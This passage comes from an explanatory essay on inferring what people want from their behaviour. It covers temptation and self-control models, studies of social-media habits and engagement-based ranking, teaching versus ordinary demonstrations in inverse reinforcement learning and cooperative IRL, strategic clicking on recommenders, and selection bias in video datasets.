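The café looks best from the start, but the doughnut would tempt either woman more at the doughnut shop's door. Evans and colleagues call Alice Naive because she plans as if she will always weigh things as she does at the start. Beth has the same preferences but is Sophisticated, so she foresees that she would give in and takes a nine-step route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. At the start, that route is worth 1.2 to her, still more than either doughnut. Without discounting, the café is worth 12 and a doughnut only 4, so both women want the café, although only Beth eats there.

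The learner works backwards from Alice's walk, as in inverse planning, but it has more to infer: how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how impatient she is, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is Naive, Sophisticated or neither. It concludes that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, or she would not have set off that way, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut.

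If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, her detour may instead mean that she wanted noodles, didn't know about the closure, and settled for the café. One walk can't rule out either explanation, so the learner keeps both.

In the last test, a walker eats doughnuts on two walks and takes the detour to the café on a third. A learner that ignores temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. The learner that allows for temptation assigns a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 27 (54%) judged that the walker preferred the café. That is close to an even split, but it suggests that they were not just counting meals.

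People did not always explain such behavior by temptation. In one experiment, 120 people first saw the walker go to the café twice, and then rated temptation as the best explanation for walks like Alice's and Beth's. In another, 71 people saw a single walk without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer branch, or an ordinary preference, such as liking the farther branch better. The learner ranked the explanations in much the same way, because temptation explains such a walk only if the values of the two foods fall within a narrow range.

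This agreement shows that the learner and the participants made similar assumptions. It can't show that either was right about the walkers, because the walkers aren't real.

### Habits, impulses and a missing option

Most of the evidence about real people comes from phones and social media. Clicks and taps are recorded actions, so companies that learn from them already have the action labels that video lacks. If what people click on differs from what they want, recovering every action from a recording would not remove that difference.

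In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated how much of people's social media use comes from poor self-control. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than it would otherwise have been in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to habit. A learner that ignored habits would have to infer that a few weeks of payments had changed what these people enjoy.

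A second random group received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit on the spot, as they can with the tools built into their phones. Nobody paid them to use it, but 78% set limits low enough to sometimes block their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Before the experiment, a learner that assumed rational choice would have inferred that these people wanted those 22 minutes, when in fact they lacked a firm way to stop themselves.

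Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results. It predicts that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes less a day, a 31% reduction. This is more than twice the 22-minute reduction measured with the limits, because using an app less today also weakens tomorrow's habit. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this encouragement.

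It's less clear how much people benefited from cutting their phone use. Both groups reported fewer signs of phone addiction, such as losing sleep or scrolling mindlessly. The paid group also reported better concentration, but the changes in its happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

### More use, less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform can make its users worse off while trying to help them. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been kind.

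In their model, a person watching videos has a thoughtful side, whose wants count as her real ones, and an impulsive side that sometimes starts the next video before the thoughtful side can decide. Let v be the average value of a video while she is still interested, and W the value of whatever else she could be doing in that time. After each video she remains interested with probability q. Whether she is interested or not, each video pulls her into the next one with probability p. If she opens the app, then on average

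videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she watches while interested. The second covers those she watches after she loses interest, which give her nothing and each leave her worse off by W. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8.

| Chance of being pulled into the next video (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
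| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, opening the app would leave her worse off by 4, so she stops using it. A platform that measures success by viewing time would see its results improve steadily up to ten videos and then lose her without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the setting that maximises use always reduces the user's benefit to zero.

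Viewing time doesn't show which kind of improvement the platform has made. If p stays at 0 and more interesting videos raise q to 0.875, she also watches eight videos, but her benefit is 8 instead of 2. If videos become more tempting and more valuable at once, use and benefit may rise together for a while before they diverge.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

Twitter used to rank tweets largely by how likely each user was to engage with them, such as by replying, reposting or lingering. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what 806 American users said they wanted. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these in random order and said whether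 they wanted to see tweets like each one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| How much users wanted the tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted the tweets, politics only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |

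Across all topics, the engagement ranking did slightly better than a simple list of new tweets, so behaviour was a somewhat useful guide. But the ranking did worse than the list for politics. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, and a learner that assumed people choose rationally would have inferred that they preferred the tweets this ranking showed them.

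Milli and colleagues also re-ranked tweets for each reader by what that reader had said they wanted, which made the selection less angry and less partisan. Most of the change came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets hostile to the reader's own side, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Only about 20 tweets per reader were available, and half of those had already been selected for engagement, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might find more civil ones from the other side.

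### Quick choices and considered ones

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hurried choices are a worse guide to preferences. The researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose names suggested their race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the film.

People who had 15 minutes, and were told this was plenty, chose recommendations from their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other recommendations. For people who had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, the difference was 3.1 points. A recommender trained on the rushed choices moved recommendations from the user's own group up by 2.7 places, while one trained on the unrushed choices moved them up by about one place.

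A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not replicate the result for people's choices. The difference was 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, and either could have been due to chance. The recommender trained on rushed choices still favoured the user's own group more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices, which is puzzling if the rushed men were no more biased than the others.

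Agan and colleagues then studied two Facebook systems. News Feed learns partly from what people do while scrolling past posts, and People You May Know learns from their choices of friends, which people say they make more carefully. In the United States, 662 users rated how much they wanted to see posts from people on their feeds. Among posts that a user wanted equally, News Feed placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers grouped 200 users by religion instead of race, the difference was 1.11 places. They found no such difference in People You May Know in either country.

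This fits the idea that quick behaviour is the problem, but the two systems also differ in other ways. The ratings differed too, because the researchers asked users how familiar a possible friend was, not how much they wanted to add that person.

The American users' behaviour was more skewed towards their own group than the feed was. Posts from their own group made up 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten they were shown, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on, though the researchers recorded these reactions for only 104 people.

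Agan and colleagues found that people favoured their own racial or religious group less in considered choices than in quick ones, while Milli and colleagues found that people could favour their own political side more in considered choices. A learner therefore can't assume that people's considered preferences are more tolerant.

Some kinds of click also reflect people's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. A correlation of 1 between a person's ranking of values and the ranking in the posts would mean the two matched exactly, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

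| Posts compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Promoted by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People often reply to posts to disagree with them. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the ranking may have learned to show people posts that provoke them. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation that still needs testing. Only 149 participants supplied usable records of likes, reposts and replies, and replies were rare. When the researchers repeated the study, the ranking's correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

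### When asking misleads

People can also be wrong about what they want. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. Across 750 choices, people tended to pick the email that would take more effort to write, and urgency made no overall difference. Yet when asked afterwards what had mattered to them, people ranked urgency first on average. They mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and 66% of those they gave afterwards.

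A rule based on people's choices predicted which email they would pick 61.3% of the time. A rule based on their stated priorities was right 57.7% of the time, less often than a rule that gave every factor equal weight (58.9%). Effort had an average rank of 2.18 out of four, close behind urgency at 2.06, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences. The study measured which email people chose, not whether they were glad of the help, so it can't show that behaviour predicts satisfaction better than asking people does.

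How closely people's stated wants match their choices also depends on how they are asked. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's broad priorities for AI answers matched the general pattern of what they rewarded. On average, though, these priorities were almost unrelated to the measurable text features the researchers had chosen to represent them. A specific request for shorter answers was a better guide to how much weight a person gave to length. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people whose choices depended on very few factors still named additional factors as relevant.

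The best evidence that behaviour is a guide to satisfaction comes from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, whose app sometimes asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that signals such as likes and viewing time were above a person's average on videos they called satisfying and below it on those they called unsatisfying. Kuaishou still treats the answers as better evidence than behaviour, but the question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of those viewers respond. That gives the company less than one answer for every 10,000 views, so it has only behaviour to judge the rest by.

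### Combining behaviour with a few questions

Most recent methods therefore use a small number of answers to correct a system that learns mainly from behaviour. In Kuaishou's method, a small separate part of the ranking model learns from the answers, so that the far more numerous clicks don't outweigh them. Kuaishou then trains the main model further to rank videos higher if people call them satisfying. In live tests, this improved the company's measures of satisfaction.

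Meta asks some viewers of Facebook Reels how well a video matches their interests. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, when the company's older rules identified something as a person's true interest, they were right only 48.3% of the time. In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta reports that a model trained on the survey answers raised both satisfaction and use, so the two don't always conflict. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead ask people whether they intend to come back for similar content.

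Agan and colleagues suggest inferring what people want by comparing two behaviours, one more automatic than the other. Suppose people linger over posts from their own group 6 percentage points more often than over other posts, and comment on them 3 points more often. If lingering is twice as automatic as commenting, and bias grows in proportion, a fully considered choice would show no difference between the groups. The method doesn't need ratings of individual posts, but it does need a measure of how automatic each behaviour is, which Agan and colleagues got by asking people.

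Other systems ask people to correct what the software has inferred about them. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a person's interests in plain language and discards descriptions with too little support in their past activity. The person then reviews the rest, because activity can show that someone often watches a certain kind of video but not that they endorse the habit. *Compass* (2026) lets people say what they want more or less of while they scroll, and prompts them to refine these preferences when a relevant video appears.

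*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) argues for going further and using AI to help people think through their choices. People make mistakes but also differ in what they want, so a policy that steers everyone towards the same choice will be wrong for some of them. A conversation with an AI could in principle help each person work out which of their choices they stand by. A learner that has only a recording of Alice eating her doughnut can't have that conversation with her.

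## Does it matter whether people know they are being watched?

Suppose a camera in a park records a woman walking across the grass. If she is just on her way home, she takes whatever route suits her. If she is showing a new neighbour that people can walk there, she takes the route that makes this clear. If she knows that the council uses the footage to decide where to lay paths, and she wants one there, she crosses the grass to get one, even if the pavement would be quicker today.

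Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that she is on her way home.

### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) measured how wanting to teach changes what people do. In the main experiment, 58 people moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan were each either safe or dangerous, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost the player 2 points. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. Half of the people just played for points. The other half also learned that someone else would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

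People who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching wandered across several safe colours and stepped back and forth between them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups won about the same number of points. But safe detours didn't lose any points, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would give up to teach.

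In a simpler experiment, the learner only had to find out which of three places was the goal, and people could have shown this just by going there. People who were teaching still tended to choose a path that ruled out the other places early. They did so in an average of 1.82 of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who were not teaching.

Ho and colleagues explain this with a model of the teacher. She imagines a learner that uses inverse planning and assumes that she is just doing the task. Let P_learner(R | path) be the probability that this learner would give to the reward function R after seeing a path. The teacher then chooses paths according to

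P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_learner(R | path)^α

A larger α means that she favours informative paths more strongly.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, with no model of teaching, recovered the rewards better from demonstrations made to teach than from ordinary play. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, then showed all 464 recordings to new people, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high for recordings made to teach, which would raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to about 86%. Telling observers that the person was trying to teach them multiplied the odds by only 1.14, so most of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did.

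### When the best performance is a poor lesson

Russell's assistance game comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so she has a reason to teach the robot and it has a reason to learn.

In their example, a woman makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she prefers staples very slightly.

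| She makes | Value to her now | The robot then makes | Value to her later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

Making two staples gives the person the most value right away. But a robot that expects her to do what is best at that moment learns only that θ is below 0.5. It then acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes far too many staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. When she and the robot both play the game as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Without a robot to teach, she would have no reason to do so unless θ were exactly 0.5.

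Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated robots learning to navigate, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that performed the task as well as possible. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) found that solutions to larger games also involve teaching.

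Tutorials are the closest thing in a video archive to people deliberately teaching a robot, but they are made for human viewers. Someone showing how to poach an egg may slow down when the egg goes in and cut the part where she fills the pan, because her viewers already know how to use a tap. A robot may need to see the pan being filled more than the egg going in.

### Taking ordinary behaviour for a lesson

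A learner often can't tell which recordings are lessons. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does more harm. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether they may also walk on the grass. If they may, someone who is just passing through uses either one equally often, while someone who is teaching always walks on the grass. If they may not, both keep to the pavement. Starting from even odds, the robot's belief that walking on the grass is fine becomes:

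| She walks on | Robot assumes she is passing through | Robot assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The grass | 100% | 100% |
| The pavement | 33% | 0% |

Suppose a woman is teaching a robot and keeps to the pavement because the grass is off limits. A robot that mistakes her for a passer-by puts the chance that the grass is allowed at 33%, which is too high, but it correctly concludes that the grass is probably off limits. Now suppose she is passing through and takes the pavement even though the grass is allowed. A robot that assumes she is teaching becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a teacher would have walked on it to show that it was allowed. A robot that treats her as a passer-by also thinks the grass is probably off limits, but it is still uncertain, so it has a reason to check.

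Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, with what the person is doing written first and what the robot assumes written second. Then

U(teaching, ordinary) ≥ U(ordinary, ordinary) ≥ U(ordinary, teaching)

The left-hand inequality holds because teaching is defined as behaviour that works at least as well as ordinary behaviour for a robot that assumes it is watching ordinary behaviour. The right-hand one holds because that assumption is the best response to ordinary behaviour. So mistaking a lesson for ordinary behaviour is never worse than mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson.

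Milli and Dragan then tried both assumptions on the recordings from Ho and colleagues' coloured grid. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed ordinary behaviour inferred the rewards slightly more accurately, though the difference could have been due to chance. One likely reason is that people vary, since the model of teaching fitted only 70.0% of them better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. But the robot that assumed teaching was still the more accurate one in the simulation, so real people must also differ from the model in other ways.

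A more accurate model of teachers might not fix this, because a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In an example adapted from Milli and Dragan's proof, three people want tea and six want coffee. One of the tea drinkers and two of the coffee drinkers open the same cupboard, and everyone else does something that reveals their choice. An accurate model predicts that a third of each group opens the cupboard. A learner that uses this model and assumes tea and coffee are equally popular gives even odds on anyone who opens the cupboard. A worse model predicts that two thirds of coffee drinkers open it, but still a third of tea drinkers. With that model, the learner gives odds of two to one on coffee. Those odds are exactly right for these nine people, because the model's mistake cancels out the learner's mistake about how popular coffee is.

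Human observers may be less easily misled than the robot. In a fuller analysis of the observer experiment, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, found no clear difference in the effect of calling behavior a lesson, whether it was a real lesson or ordinary play.

### Clicking to influence an algorithm

Milli and Dragan's proof applies only when the person and the learner want the same thing. People who use recommendation systems sometimes want to steer the system or hide from it.

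In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player to test whether people adapt their behaviour to what they think an algorithm is learning. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about people's general preferences. After a five-minute warm-up, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. Everyone then listened for another five minutes. The player actually chose songs at random throughout.

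People who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought that listening time mattered most. People given no new information fell in between. Expecting recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip more songs within the first five seconds. They were probably not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because the people told about listening time cut back on likes and dislikes, which their instructions had not mentioned. The evidence that people also adjusted their listening times to suit the algorithm was weak.

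In a survey afterwards, about 47% described doing something similar on real platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its totals varied a good deal between runs. One person had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they liked so that the algorithm wouldn't send them too many similar ones, or used private browsing to keep something off their record.

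These clicks were deliberate, unlike the impulsive ones that platforms also collect, but it would still be a mistake to take them at face value. Cen and colleagues point out that if likes rise after a platform changes its algorithm, people may be enjoying the new recommendations or trying to correct them. The experiment was about music, where little is at stake, and participants were told what the algorithm was tracking, which platforms seldom tell their users.

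Recordings of office work could have the same problem. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later in June, the company decided to pause the whole programme, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Even if nobody worked differently while being recorded, the short pauses could have biased the data, because people probably wouldn't pause at random.

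### What gets into a public archive

Most publicly uploaded videos are unpolished. RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy* reports that only 38% of a random sample of 10,016 YouTube videos had any editing. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) describes homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings and three-second clips of ceremonies. Nearly 30% of the videos that its researchers sorted by hand were about video games, which helps explain why games are a convenient source of training data.

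Viewers see a much narrower selection. Only 13% of the videos in the Initiative's sample had more than 1,000 views, and the top 16 videos received over half of all views.

Researchers who build datasets often select in the same direction. For *HowTo100M*, Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) collected 1.22 million narrated videos by searching YouTube for how to do about 23,000 tasks. They kept only the top 200 results for each search and dropped videos with fewer than 100 views, because these were often "of poor quality" or "amateurish". RedShark News reports that the average YouTube video has 41 views. This must be the median, because the 13% of videos with more than 1,000 views would alone put the mean above 130. The 100-view rule would therefore exclude more than half of all YouTube videos.

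The resulting collection is mostly lessons. When Miech and colleagues checked 100 of the videos, 71 were instructional. They also checked 400 short clips, and only 51% showed at least one object or action that the speaker mentioned, so even a teacher's words often don't describe what is on the screen.

Views measure popularity rather than skill, so these figures don't show that skilled people are over-represented. The filter OpenAI used on its Minecraft videos didn't select for skill either, since it removed footage with things like logos and webcam pictures.

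Some robot-learning researchers remove failed attempts from their data. *RoboBrain* (2025) selected 51,403 recordings from a large robot dataset and discarded failed tasks, on the grounds that they hinder learning. It also left out recordings in which something covered the target object or the robot's gripper. But a successful demonstration can still be a poor example. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) describes people teaching a robot to pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, a grip that may slip when the robot tries it.

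Removing failures can also distort what a learner infers about preferences. Suppose tossing a pancake goes wrong half the time, but people cut every failed toss before uploading, so tossing always works in the videos. A learner that then sees a man turn his pancake with a spatula will infer that he doesn't like tossing, when he may love it but not want to risk losing the pancake. Correcting for this would require the number of failed tosses people had cut, which none of these datasets records.
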